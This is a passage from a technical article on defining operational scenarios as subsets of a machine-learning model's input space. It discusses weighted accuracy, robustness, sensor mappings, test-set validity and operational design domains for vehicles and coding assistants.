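# Operational scenarios as subsets of a model's input space, and their use in testing machine-learning systems

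## Why an average score can hide failures in use

An operational scenario is a way of using a system, such as driving in rain or asking a coding assistant to build a database. Engineers who test machine-learning models (programs that learn their behaviour from example data) often treat a scenario as the set of all inputs a model could receive during that use. This lets them measure how the model performs in rain, or on database work, separately from how it performs overall. They need these separate measurements because the usual score is a single average, which can be very good even when the model fails badly in one scenario.

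### The input space and the average over it

A model's input space, D, is the set of all inputs it can accept. For a model that takes camera images of a fixed size, D contains every possible image of that size. For a large language model, D contains every possible written prompt.

These sets are enormous. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), part 2 of a series from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives $256^{3n}$ as the upper limit on the number of 8-bit colour images with n pixels, since each pixel has three colour values and each value has 256 settings. Even for a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail, that limit is a number about 7,400 digits long. The set of valid English sentences is infinite.

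Nobody can run a model on all of D, and most of D would be useless for testing because almost every possible image is coloured static. Testers draw a sample of inputs like those the model will meet in use, called a test set, and measure the share that the model gets right. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) explain the statistical reasoning in *Machine Learning Robustness*. The average over a sample estimates the expected value over the whole distribution of inputs, where common inputs count for more than rare ones. The standard theory assumes that the training and test data are drawn independently from the same distribution.

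Suppose that use divides into conditions that do not overlap, such as dry weather and rain. Write $w_s$ for the share of inputs that fall under condition s, and $a_s$ for the model's accuracy there. The overall accuracy is then

$$a = \sum_s w_s\, a_s .$$

A condition with a small share hardly moves the total, whatever happens inside it. Take two object detectors, models that find cars, people and signs in an image, and count an image as correct when the detector gets everything in it right. In the test set 5% of the images show rain. Detector A has an accuracy of 96% in both kinds of weather. Detector B has 98% in dry weather and 58% in rain. Since 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 58 = 96, both score 96% overall. On a test set of 1,000 images the errors fall like this:

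| Weather | Images | Errors, detector A | Errors, detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 950 | 38 | 19 |
| Rain | 50 | 2 | 21 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 40 |

If the test set mirrors real use and every error is equally serious, 96% is the right forecast of how often either detector will be correct, and a buyer who cares only about the total number of errors has no reason to prefer A. But errors in use are not spread evenly over time. A car that sets off in a storm may be in the rain for the whole trip, and detector B will get about two images in five wrong for as long as the storm lasts.

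The forecast also holds only while the mix of conditions stays the same. In a city where 40% of the images show rain, detector A still scores 96% but detector B drops to 82%, although neither model has changed. ISO/IEC's draft third part of the series, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), gives a similar example. Developers intend a speech recogniser for German speakers, half of them men and half women. In practice, 80% of the speakers are men, and the observed performance can change for that reason alone.

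Splitting the test set after the fact can reveal a problem but may not measure it precisely. Fifty rainy images are enough to suggest that detector B does poorly in rain, but the usual 95% margin of error on a score of 58% from 50 images is about 14 percentage points either way. A tester who wants a more precise estimate needs more rainy images than an ordinary sample contains.

Real evaluations show the same effect. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) concerns the use of model output in place of answers from human research participants. It describes full-sample accuracy as a weighted average that the largest groups dominate, and adds that a model can learn population-level figures, say from published polls in its training data, without learning how groups within the population differ. It recommends reporting the worst group's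 result next to the average.

In medical data, accuracy within a subgroup can also hide failures, because it is still an average over people who have the condition and people who don't. If most don't have it, a model can miss nearly every true case and still score well. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), a clinical model reached 89% accuracy both on men with a high body-mass index and on a subgroup defined by support devices and the need for an interpreter. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it caught, was about 10% for the men, with a stated uncertainty of ten points, and about 37% for the other subgroup. Testers who divide inputs into subsets therefore still need to choose a suitable measure.

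A condition can also be missing from the test, in which case no breakdown of the results will reveal failures under it. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) audits models that detect leaks in pipes carrying two phases, such as air and water. On one data set, GPLA-12, accuracy fell by 61.4 percentage points when the evaluation kept whole groups of recordings out of training. A model trained on one recording set-up failed on another, even though it was predicting the same quantity. The data contained only four such groups, and the paper warns that this gives little statistical power and does not amount to independent confirmation. I would not rely on the exact figure, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to noise.

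### Robustness, with and without an attacker

Detector B lacks robustness. The first part of the standards series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), defines robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". A note adds that the document deals mainly with circumstances in the input data, but that the definition is worded broadly so as not to exclude others, such as hardware failure.

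No system meets this definition if it is taken literally, because no detector works with its lens covered. Ben Braiek and Khomh therefore include two limits in their definition. They call a model robust if input changes from a stated domain of potential changes do not reduce its performance beyond a permitted tolerance. The tolerance depends on the job, and it is much tighter for a model that supports clinical decisions than for a spam filter. If the change is rain and the tolerance is a loss of ten points, detector A passes and detector B fails by a wide margin.

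Researchers divide the subject according to where the change comes from. Adversarial robustness concerns changes that an attacker picks in order to make the model fail. The attacker might add noise to a medical image, too faint for a human to see, so that a model labels a mole as a malignant tumour. Interest in such inputs goes back to work by Szegedy and colleagues in 2014, and the standard way to measure resistance to them is to look for the smallest change that does the damage. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, give the measure that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed for classifiers, models that assign each input to a class. For a model M and an input x,

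$$\Delta(x, M) = \min\{\lVert x' - x\rVert : M(x') \neq M(x)\},$$

which is the distance from x to the nearest input that gets a different output. Dividing by the size of x and averaging over the distribution of inputs gives the model's score:

$$\rho(M) = E_x\!\left[\frac{\Delta(x, M)}{\lVert x\rVert}\right].$$

The higher the score, the more an attacker has to alter a typical input.

Operational robustness is a model's ability to maintain its performance when the conditions of use vary naturally, with no attacker. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, give the example of an autonomous vehicle that should drive safely in rain, snow and fog as well as in fine weather. Ben Braiek and Khomh call this non-adversarial robustness. They give the example of traffic signs under heavy snow in a region where it rarely snows, so the training images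 contain hardly any snow-covered signs.

A good result on one kind of robustness is weak evidence of the other. Heavy rain alters a large part of an image, so a guarantee that covers only tiny changes does not cover the same street in heavy rain. The particular faint pattern that an attacker computes is also very unlikely to occur by chance in a month of bad weather. But the two kinds are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Ben Braiek and Khomh use sunglasses on a face as an example of an attack on a face detector, but people also wear sunglasses because the sun is out, and the image could be identical in both cases.

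Paul and colleagues describe roughly four steps in existing methods for testing operational robustness. The tester identifies the scenarios, builds a test set for each, runs the model on every set, and judges robustness from the combined results. Most of the difficulty is in the first two steps, because the value of a score for "rain" depends on how well the scenarios were chosen and how well the test images represent rain.

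In what Paul and colleagues call a macro approach, testers compare performance between scenarios, for instance to check that an object detector stays above 90% accuracy in all weather. In the micro approach, they change single inputs within a scenario, such as by swapping one word of a prompt for a synonym, to see how much change it takes to alter the model's behaviour.

It is debatable whether the macro comparison should be called "robustness". The ISO/IEC draft separates robustness from the analysis of performance on parts of the domain because they have different purposes. A robustness test examines the response to some undesirable feature or condition. Rain fits that description, and the draft lists weather among its examples of perturbations, but a request for database code is just one of the ordinary jobs people give a coding assistant. On the draft's terms, comparing database prompts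 with other prompts would look more like performance analysis, while Paul and colleagues count variation across coding topics as a macro robustness property. The measurements could be the same under either name, but the wider usage has the advantage that one vocabulary covers both the car and the coding assistant.

### How "scenario" came to mean a set of inputs

Software engineers used the word "scenario" long before they had language models to test, but with a different meaning. *ScenEval* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024) explains that a scenario in traditional software is typically a linear sequence of interactions between the user and the system, citing Ivar Jacobson's 1992 book on use cases, which are descriptions of how people use a system to reach a goal. By 2003 the testing specialist Cem Kaner was using "scenario test" for a test that is based on a credible story of use, is complex enough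 to exercise the system, and has an outcome that is easy to judge.

In one scenario for a cash machine, the customer inserts a card, types a PIN, asks for an amount, and takes the money. To turn this scenario into a test, the engineer chooses a specific card, PIN and amount, follows the steps, and checks that the machine pays out. Other scenarios cover cases such as a wrong PIN or an empty account.

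An object detector takes one image and returns one answer, so there is no such story to follow. An image of a rainy scene goes through the same computation as an image of a dry one. Paul and colleagues write that in machine-learning applications, a scenario is often a category of input queries that represent the same operational situation. They conclude that the traditional techniques do not carry over straightforwardly.

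The change in what "scenario" means also changes what a test result looks like. When a scenario is a sequence of steps, such as a withdrawal from a cash machine, an engineer can go through the steps and report that the withdrawal worked. When it is a category of inputs, such as images taken in rain, there are countless images and the detector will get some right and others wrong, so the result is a rate that depends on which images the tester chose. The tester then has to decide what belongs in the category and whether the sample represents it fairly, which are questions that barely arise for a sequence of steps. Vehicle standards still use "scenario" in the older sense, for a sequence of scenes on the road, but "driving scenario" is the safer term for that.

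In their 2026 paper on micro operational robustness, Paul and colleagues express the newer sense of "scenario" using sets. A scenario s corresponds to a sub-domain $D^s$ of the input space, made up of the inputs that satisfy an operational condition. The first of their two examples is driving in rain, a scenario in the operation of an autonomous vehicle. For the vehicle's object detector, which receives only images, the scenario becomes the set of road-traffic images that satisfy the condition of rainy weather.

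In the other case, a developer uses a language model to write a database component for the back end of a SaaS application, which customers use over the internet instead of installing. Paul and colleagues take the scenario to be the set of prompts that describe coding tasks for generating statements in SQL, the standard language for querying and changing relational databases. The set would include a prompt asking for an SQL query that lists all customers with unpaid invoices, but not one asking for a program that reverses a string.

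## What it means for a scenario to be a set of inputs

Write D for the input space and s for a scenario. The scenario sub-domain is

$$D^s = \{x \in D : x \text{ satisfies the operational condition of } s\}.$$

For an object detector and the condition "it is raining", $D^s$ contains the rainy images. The second part of ISO/IEC's robustness series defines a similar idea, a "domain", as a set of possible inputs characterised by attributes of the environment. An attribute can be quantitative or qualitative, and a person or a machine must be able to distinguish it. The examples for a system that captures faces include a face of at least 40 by 40 pixels with more than 70% of it visible.

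Testers can then combine scenarios as they would any sets. Heavy rain nests inside rain, because every image of heavy rain is also an image of rain. Rain and night overlap, and the overlap is the rainy night:

$$D^{\text{rainy night}} = D^{\text{rain}} \cap D^{\text{night}}.$$

Adding the sizes of overlapping scenarios counts some inputs more than once. Suppose a test set of 1,000 images has 50 taken in rain and 300 taken at night, and 15 of these are in both groups. Adding the groups gives 350, but they contain only 335 different images. The formula that calculates overall accuracy from shares works only for conditions that do not overlap, so the tester has to divide the images into four groups: 15 rainy nights, 35 rainy days, 285 dry nights and 665 dry days. Scenarios for coding prompts can overlap too. Paul and colleagues divide code generation into sub-scenarios by topic and by complexity.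 Every prompt has both, so "difficult database tasks" is the intersection of a topic and a complexity level.

### From the world to the input

The definition of $D^s$ is missing a step, which is how a condition on the world becomes a condition on inputs. "It is raining" is a fact about the weather, but an object detector receives only pixels. Similarly, "a developer is building a database component" is a fact about a person's work, but the language model receives only text.

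Let W be the set of possible states of the world, and let the sensor function $h: W \to D$ give the input that each state produces. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, use the same setup for images and text. For handwritten digits, the world contains people with pens, and the function covers the camera and the digitising. For product reviews, the world contains the writers and their emotions, and the function is the process of writing and collecting reviews. They point out that nobody needs an exact mathematical model of the world or the function. This matters because we usually have only partial knowledge, such as that each person was trying to draw one of ten digits.

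The operational condition picks out a set of world states, $W^s$. The inputs that can arise in the scenario are then the images of those states under the sensor function, $h(W^s)$. Going back from an input to the world is harder. LaValle's *11.1.1 Sensors* (2020), a textbook section on robot sensing, defines the preimage of a reading, which in the present notation is

$$H(x) = \{w \in W : h(w) = x\},$$

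the set of all states that would give the reading x. A sensor that reports only whether a whole number is odd or even leaves infinitely many candidates. Cameras lose less than that, but they do lose information. *Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (2022) describes the usual sensor as one that nobody can invert, because several states give the same observation. A car deep in a tunnel can record the same image whether or not it is raining on the hill above.

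"The set of rainy images" now has two readings. It could mean the images that rain can produce, or the images that only rain can produce:

$$D^s_{\text{possible}} = h(W^s), \qquad D^s_{\text{certain}} = \{x \in h(W) : H(x) \subseteq W^s\}.$$

The tunnel image is in the possible sets for both rain and dry weather, but in neither certain set. An image of a street with visible streaks of falling water is in the certain set for rain, unless the rain is artificial, as on a film set.

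Real sensors also add noise, so one state of the world can give several inputs. ISO/IEC's example is a medical scanner that never produces quite the same image of a patient twice. *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering* (2024) accounts for this by replacing the sensor function's single output with a probability for each possible output. A state can then belong to the preimages of several inputs, whereas without noise it belongs to only one.

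The missing step also makes the intersection above unreliable. A crude sensor might record only the brightness of the street, on a scale from 1 to 3. A dry day gives 3, a rainy day gives 2, a dry night under street lamps gives 2, and a rainy night gives 1. Rain can produce readings of 1 and 2, and so can night, so the intersection of the two sets of readings includes 2, even though a rainy night only ever gives 1. Intersecting the world states first and then applying the sensor function avoids this error. In practice, this means selecting images by their recorded weather and time together, instead of intersecting a set of rain images with a set of night images.

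*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) argues that a tester has no hope of deciding from the image alone, without information about the scene, whether an input meets a condition such as "the image contains pedestrians". Nobody can describe which grids of pixel values make sense as images. A procedure that could find the pedestrians in any image without error would already have solved the problem the car's software is meant to solve.

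The argument is weaker for rain. Recognising rain is a different task from finding cars, so a tester can use a rain classifier or a human labeller without assuming a perfect object detector. The classifier's own mistakes still end up in the test set.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues define the condition in terms of a simulator's parameters, which gives it an exact meaning. The simulator turns a list of parameters, such as the weather and the number and positions of pedestrians, into an image. A tester can then define the rainy images as everything the simulator draws when the rain parameter is above zero. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a similar function from configurations to images, so a single interval of configurations represents an infinite set of images. The limitation is that "pedestrian" now means whatever the simulator draws as one, and a proof that covers all of the simulator's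 rainy images does not cover rain on a real lens.

These problems do not arise when the inputs already have a meaning. Girard-Satabin and colleagues contrast perception with a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which takes the position of an intruding aircraft as one of its inputs. "The intruder is less than two kilometres away" is an inequality on such inputs that anyone can check.

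### Hard cases of membership

Someone who knew the exact rainfall and the size of every drop in a drizzle could still hesitate to call it rain, because the word "rain" is vague. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) warns against "fuzzy" boundaries. A threshold, such as half a millimetre of rain an hour, makes the scenario an ordinary subset of the input space. The alternative is graded membership, where a number $\mu(x)$ between 0 and 1 gives the degree to which an input $x$ belongs to the scenario.

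Whether drizzle counts as rain affects the score. Detector B, the object detector that did badly in the rain, got 21 of its 50 rainy images wrong. Suppose that 10 of the 50 show drizzle, with one error, and 40 show heavier rain, with 20 errors. If drizzle counts as rain, the accuracy is 58%. If it does not, the accuracy is 50%. If each drizzle image counts for 0.3 of an image, the weighted accuracy is 22.7 out of 43, or about 53%, but the choice of 0.3 is also arbitrary. It seems better to draw the threshold somewhere and report drizzle on its own line. Paul and colleagues mention drizzle as a small departure from fine weather, in which a car should drive just as it does when it is dry.

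A membership of 0.3 is also different from a 30% chance of rain. A probability is the right measure for the image from the tunnel, because the weather on the hill is definitely either wet or dry, but the image doesn't show which.

In the next case, the rain has stopped but the road is still wet, so headlights reflect off the surface and lorries throw up spray. An image of this road is outside the scenario if the condition is "it is raining", although the reflections may impair a detector as much as falling rain would. A tester who cares about reflections should use an operational condition such as "the road surface is wet", which an ordinary subset can represent. The image alone may not show whether it is raining, because a road ten minutes after a shower can look the same as a road in very light rain. The tester then needs provenance, a record of where the input came from, such as the time,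 place and rain gauge reading.

Prompts raise a similar problem when the relevant word is missing. A user might ask for a website where club members can log in and look up their past bookings. The prompt never mentions a database, but most developers would use one. A keyword search can check whether a prompt contains the word "database". Paul and colleagues' condition, that the prompt describes a task of generating SQL statements, depends instead on the work requested. The scenario can still be defined as a subset of prompts if a competent person reads them to decide which belong, rather than searching for words. A few prompts will remain borderline, since a very small club could keep its bookings in a plain file.

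Two people might send exactly the same prompt, asking for a query that lists all customers with unpaid invoices. One is a student doing an exercise, and the other will run the query every night on ten million records. Their requests are the same element of D, so no subset of D can include one and leave out the other, and the model cannot treat them differently. The purpose still matters when the tester marks the answer, because a query that returns the right rows after an hour may be fine for the exercise but useless for the nightly run. The tester therefore has to attach the purpose to the prompt as a label, and the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output counts as a failure, has to take the label into account. Paul and colleagues include a "specific usage purpose" in their description of a scenario, but in this case the set of inputs cannot represent that purpose.

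A scenario that depends on the earlier turns of a conversation can still be an ordinary subset of the input space D, if D is the set of whole texts that the model receives. For example, "Now add a column for phone numbers" could refer to a database table, a spreadsheet or a printed form, and only the earlier turns show which. If D were the set of single messages, no subset of it could separate these cases. Chat programs usually send the earlier turns to the model along with each new message, so defining D as the set of whole texts is also more accurate. LaValle describes a similar kind of sensor, whose reading can depend on every state up to the present one. Reusing a recorded conversation to test a new model is still awkward, because the earlier turns include the old model's answers, and the new model must continue from answers that it might never have given.

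That awkwardness becomes the whole problem for a system that acts. A driving policy is a program that turns inputs into steering and braking, and a software agent is a model that runs commands and receives the results. If $w_k$ is the state of the world at step k and M is the system, then

$$x_k = h(w_k), \qquad a_k = M(x_k), \qquad w_{k+1} = F(w_k, a_k),$$

where $a_k$ is the action and F describes how the world responds. Put two driving policies in the same rain, at the same distance behind a lorry. One brakes early, and its later images show the lorry far ahead. The other brakes late and soon receives an image filled by the lorry's rear doors. All of these images belong to $D^{\text{rain}}$, but the policies met different ones because of what they did themselves. A software agent that misspells the name of a column gets an error message as its next input, which a more careful agent never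 has to deal with.

Testing a model inside the wider system requires whole sequences of inputs. The scenario has to fix the starting state and the behaviour of the surroundings, and leave the later inputs open. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) calls for scenarios of this kind in such tests, and defines an operational scenario as an imagined sequence of events that includes interaction with the environment and users. This is close to the "driving scenario" of the vehicle standards. The object detector inside the car can still be tested separately on single images, but the result doesn't measure how well the car drives.

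### Why the set alone does not give a score

Suppose that two testers agree on every one of these cases. They have exactly the same $D^{\text{rain}}$, with drizzle inside it. They can still report different accuracies for the same detector, because accuracy is an average and an average needs weights:

$$a_s = \sum_{x \in D^s} P_s(x)\, c(x).$$

Here c(x) is 1 if the detector gets x right and 0 if it does not, and $P_s$ is a probability distribution over $D^s$, which gives the chance of meeting each input when the scenario occurs. The set fixes which inputs appear in the sum but not how much each one counts. Detector B is right on 90% of drizzle images and 50% of images of heavier rain, so its score depends on the mix:

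| Tester | Drizzle images | Images of heavier rain | Reported accuracy in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a stormy region | 10 | 40 | 58% |
| In a drizzly region | 40 | 10 | 82% |

Neither tester has made a mistake, and the 24 points between them have nothing to do with sampling noise.

The weight of an input x in the rain scenario is the probability that the world is in one of the states in H(x), given that it is raining. This probability depends on where and when the car drives. For a coding assistant, the weights depend on who the users are. Treating every possible image as equally likely would bias the weights toward whichever kind of rain has the most distinct pixel patterns, and the number of patterns doesn't indicate how often that kind of rain falls.

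Measures of sensitivity to small changes also depend on the data distribution. Paul and colleagues define a model's robustness within a scenario as an expected value over that distribution, so a different distribution over the same set of inputs can give a different result.

Some claims depend only on the set, such as the claim that a detector is right on every member of $D^s$. If that claim is true, the detector scores 100% whatever the weights, and a single failure refutes it. Formal verification tries to prove such claims mathematically. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) criticises the field for not dealing with the problem of characterising a set of images, and for mostly proving results about small changes to single images instead. A tester who knows the set but not the weights can also give a range for accuracy. If the rates for drizzle and heavier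 rain are right, detector B's accuracy lies between 50% and 90% whatever the mix, but that range is too wide for most decisions.

### Stating the boundary by rule and by example

A rule sets limits on measurable quantities. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railway applications, reports limits that domain experts set for an image-based system: a rotation between −30 and +30 degrees, a shift of the piece in the image by up to 5 millimetres, and an acceptable brightness. Everyone who applies such a rule gets the same answer about whether an input belongs to the scenario. The rule also applies to inputs that nobody has collected yet, but it limits only the quantities that someone thought to include.

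The other way to define a scenario is to collect inputs that belong to it and inputs that do not. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on landing aircraft with cameras, explains that this is often necessary because engineers usually turn to machine learning when they cannot fully specify the domain, since a model can learn from examples instead. But examples alone do not determine whether a new input belongs, so someone must add a way of generalising from them. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes building a region around sampled points that belong, with a constraint that keeps the region consistent with points outside. Each input then gets a bounded degree of affinity to the region, and the order of the samples does not affect the result. The quality of the boundary depends on the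 samples, so if all the rainy examples come from one camera, the region may reflect the characteristics of that camera rather than rain.

*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) uses both rules and examples to define where an uncertainty estimator, a component that reports how far to trust a model's output, should work reliably. This is the estimator's operational design domain, the full set of operating conditions for which its designers built it. The rules are thresholds on meaningful dimensions, such as the type of traffic and the lighting. The examples, collected separately, are cases inside the domain, outside it and on its border. When the two are compared, a case on the wrong side of a threshold can show that the threshold is in the wrong place or that a dimension is missing.

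A rule for rain can be compared with how a few people sort images into rainy and not rainy. The rule might be that the nearest weather station records at least half a millimetre an hour. An image from a tunnel during a storm satisfies this rule, but nobody would sort it as rainy. The rule lacks a dimension for whether the road is open to the sky. People would sort an image of spray behind a lorry on a drying road as rainy, though it fails the rule. For database tasks, the rule might be that a correct answer contains an SQL statement, and a request for code that uses a library to generate the SQL internally is a border case. Neither the rule nor the example is automatically right in these conflicts, so the tester has to go back to the reason for the test and decide which to correct.

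Sicking and colleagues think a specification in a space with so many dimensions is by nature approximate and incomplete, and that parts of it may contradict each other. They therefore do not expect to end up with a perfect boundary.

Many testers have neither a rule nor a collection of examples. Paul and colleagues remark that $D^s$ usually has no formal definition, and that a tester who changes how inputs are generated also changes the scenario. This is a fair description of practice but a dangerous principle. If the generating program defines the scenario, everything it produces belongs to the scenario by definition, even if a faulty rain generator covers the street in white dots. A tester could catch that fault by checking the inputs against even a rough description of the scenario, written separately from the program.

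### Validity and representativeness

A test set T is valid for a scenario s if every input in T belongs to s, that is, if $T \subseteq D^s$. It is representative if the mix of inputs in T matches the distribution $P_s$, at least in the features that affect the model's performance. A set can have either property without the other. Fifty images from one storm on one street are valid for rain but represent rain across a whole country poorly. Fifty images from a random sample of the year's rainy trips may represent rain well, but the set is not valid if five of them were taken in dry weather and mislabelled as rain.

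Invalid inputs bias the score. Detector B scores 58% in rain and 98% in dry weather. If a tenth of the "rainy" images are really dry, the expected result is 0.9 × 58 + 0.1 × 98 = 62%. Collecting more images with the same rate of labelling errors narrows the margin of error around 62% instead of the correct 58%. Strict validity allows no invalid inputs, but for a large set a tester will usually have to recheck a random sample of the labels and estimate how many are wrong.

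For text, validity can depend on a judgement about people. Paul and colleagues study a scenario in which users choose different words of similar meaning, which they simulate by replacing words automatically. In a request to replace one character of a text with another, one variant has "protagonist" in place of "character". They deliberately keep ill-fitting words because human users also make mistakes. Probably few users would make that one, and we cannot tell from the formula $T \subseteq D^s$ whether they would. Paul and colleagues also want to include every variant within a stated distance of the original, but this is a requirement about coverage, separate from validity.

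Representativeness is always relative to a target. ISO/IEC calls for training data that is representative of the data expected in use, while AMLAS calls for operational scenarios that represent the real ones a system may encounter. Covering every important situation is a different aim. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation, and calls for test cases that cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. A set with one image of each essential situation would cover them all, but it would not reflect how often each one occurs.

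Testers sometimes make a set unrepresentative on purpose, to get enough examples of something rare. This does no harm if they record the relevant feature. The tester in the stormy region has 10 images of drizzle and 40 of heavier rain, with accuracies of 90% and 50%. Weighting these by the drizzly region's mix gives 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%, the figure the other tester found. The estimate is imprecise because most of its weight rests on ten images, but the tester could calculate it only because the rain's intensity had been recorded.

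### Neighbouring ideas

A task is what a model has to do with its input. A detector can perform the same task, finding cars, in two scenarios, rain and sunshine. With a language model, tasks and scenarios are harder to distinguish, because "the task is to write SQL" can itself be the operational condition. They are still different, since one scenario can contain several tasks. In the scenario "work on the bank's payment system", a developer may ask for new code, an explanation of old code and a repair.

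A data slice is a subset of a particular data set $T$, and the slice for a scenario with input set $D^s$ is $T \cap D^s$. This slice can be empty even if the scenario contains inputs. For example, a set of street images from Singapore has no slice for snow, but snow is still a scenario for any car sold in Norway. A slice also doesn't have to correspond to a condition of use. Automatic slice discovery software looks for groups of inputs on which the model makes many errors, and the inputs in such a group may have nothing in common that a person can name.

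A demographic subgroup is a set of people, and the same person can produce inputs in different scenarios. A woman might speak to a speech recogniser in a quiet kitchen and later in a noisy car. A tester can turn her subgroup into a condition on inputs, "the speaker is a woman", and measure accuracy on the resulting subset just as for rain. Subgroups and scenarios differ in how one may respond to a bad result. A manufacturer can declare that its car is not for use in snow. Declaring that a diagnostic model is not for use on heavy men is much more serious, because it denies a benefit to people who can't wait for their condition to change the way a driver can wait for snow to clear.

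A model's training distribution describes the inputs it learned from, whereas a scenario depends on how people use the model. Retraining changes the training distribution but not $D^s$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions that engineers designed the system for. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the model may not have learned it if only a few training images contain it. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs might go off for both signs, although the Chinese sign means that the car is somewhere it should not be and the European sign exposes a fault that the engineers have to fix.

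## Describing and combining operating conditions

The Chinese sign falls outside the traffic-sign detector's operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from the car industry. SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, defines it in J3016, the document that also sets out six levels of driving automation. The ODD consists of the conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function" (quoted in Shakeri, 2024, *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*). The definition's examples include limits on environment, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

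ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*, 2023) sets requirements for describing an operational design domain (ODD). It applies mainly to driving automation levels 3 and 4, where the system does all the driving but only under certain conditions. At level 5, the ODD is unlimited.

The ODD covers all intended use, and a scenario is a part of it. Suppose a car's ODD is motorways, by day or night, in dry weather or light rain. "Motorway at night" and "light rain" are then scenarios inside the ODD, but they do not have ODDs of their own. ASAM, an association of car manufacturers, suppliers and research institutes that writes standards for development and testing, insists that an automated driving feature has one ODD, rather than separate ones for conditions such as day and night.

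The draft ISO standard *Road Vehicles* (2022) gives the example of a system that can handle only light rain, below 2.5 millimetres an hour. The scenario "rain", with no limit on how heavy, is only partly inside this system's ODD. The set of rainy images therefore contains some that the detector must get right and others that it should never have to deal with, and a single accuracy figure for "rain" would mix the two. Tests in heavier rain are still worth running to check other behaviour, such as whether the system stays off when a driver tries to switch it on.

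A driving scenario, in the vehicle standards' sense of a sequence of scenes, also differs from an ODD in that it describes events. An ODD may include lorries on the road, while a driving scenario also describes what a lorry does, for example that it brakes hard when the car is 30 metres behind it. According to the ISO draft, the events can take place inside or outside the ODD.

### Attributes, and what an ODD leaves unsaid

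The ISO draft sorts the attributes of an ODD into three groups. Scenery elements are things that stay in one place, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. A bridge that opens for ships is also scenery, because it changes state without changing location. Environmental conditions cover weather, particles in the air, illumination and the data connection. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

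The attributes in each group form a hierarchy, and an operational design domain (ODD) that allows a general attribute also allows everything below it. For example, an ODD that allows "rainfall" also allows a cloudburst. If a car can handle only light rain, its maker therefore has to specify that limit at a lower level of the hierarchy.

The attributes needed vary by industry. *PEGASUS*, a method for testing automated driving, describes a scene in six layers: road layout, infrastructure, temporary changes, moving objects, environment and digital information. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* adds a seventh layer for the farm work, because a combine harvester's speed and path depend on the threshing. For a coding assistant, a tester might describe conditions by programming language, kind of task, task difficulty and amount of existing code.

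An author also has to decide what it means when the ODD does not mention an attribute. ASAM's OpenODD is a standard for writing ODDs that both people and simulators can read, and ASAM (2025) lists April 2025 as the release date of version 1.0.0. The earlier OpenODD concept paper describes a restrictive mode, in which anything the author does not mention is outside the ODD, and a permissive mode, in which it is inside. Authors can set the mode for the whole ODD or for individual attributes.

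Omissions lead to different mistakes in the two modes. If an author forgets to mention illumination in restrictive mode, the ODD rules out day, dusk and night, so the car can never drive, and someone will notice at the first attempt to use it. Forgetting to mention fog in permissive mode amounts to promising that the car can drive in fog, and nobody may notice the mistake until the car does so. In a similar example from ASAM, a permissive ODD that leaves out lane width would allow a lane 1.5 metres wide, which is too narrow for most cars.

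Neither mode helps with an attribute that is missing from the list. If the list has no entry for smoke, even a restrictive ODD does not exclude smoke. ASAM accepts that no list of attributes can be exhaustive, and asks only that an ODD be complete relative to the list it uses, so that every situation on that list is either inside or outside the ODD.

### Conditions as combinations of values

Shakeri gives this idea a mathematical form. Each attribute i has a set of possible values, $V_i$. The operational domain (OD) is the set of all combinations that take one value from each attribute:

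$$\text{OD} = V_1 \times V_2 \times \dots \times V_n .$$

One such combination is a tuple, an ordered list of values such as (motorway, no pedestrian, 50 km/h). The ODD is the subset of tuples that satisfy a specification:

$$\text{ODD} = \{v \in \text{OD} : v \text{ satisfies the specification}\}.$$

In Shakeri's example the attributes are road type (motorway, regional or rural), whether a pedestrian is present, and speed. The first two give six combinations, of which the specification permits only a motorway with no pedestrian. Speed can take any value in a range, so including it gives the ODD infinitely many members, but three short statements still describe it. Shakeri therefore separates the ODD, which is a set, from the specification, which is a text. He also objects to the phrase "ODD taxonomy" in ISO 34503, because the standard's list of attributes describes the operational domain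 and is the same for every vehicle, whereas an ODD belongs to one system and changes whenever its engineers change the sensors.

Turning a text into a set is hard, even in this deliberately simple example. The text allows speeds "up to" 60 km/h, but the formula requires a speed below 60 km/h. The text also limits the car to motorways where pedestrians are prohibited, while the formula requires that no pedestrian be present. If someone climbs out of a broken-down car and walks along the hard shoulder, the automated car is still inside its ODD according to the text and has to cope with the person, but it is outside its ODD according to the formula. A tester working from the formula might therefore never check whether the detector can find a pedestrian on a motorway.

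Tuples describe the world and not the model's input, so they supply the step before the sensor function. Write $\alpha(w)$ for the tuple that describes the world state w. The states in scenario s are

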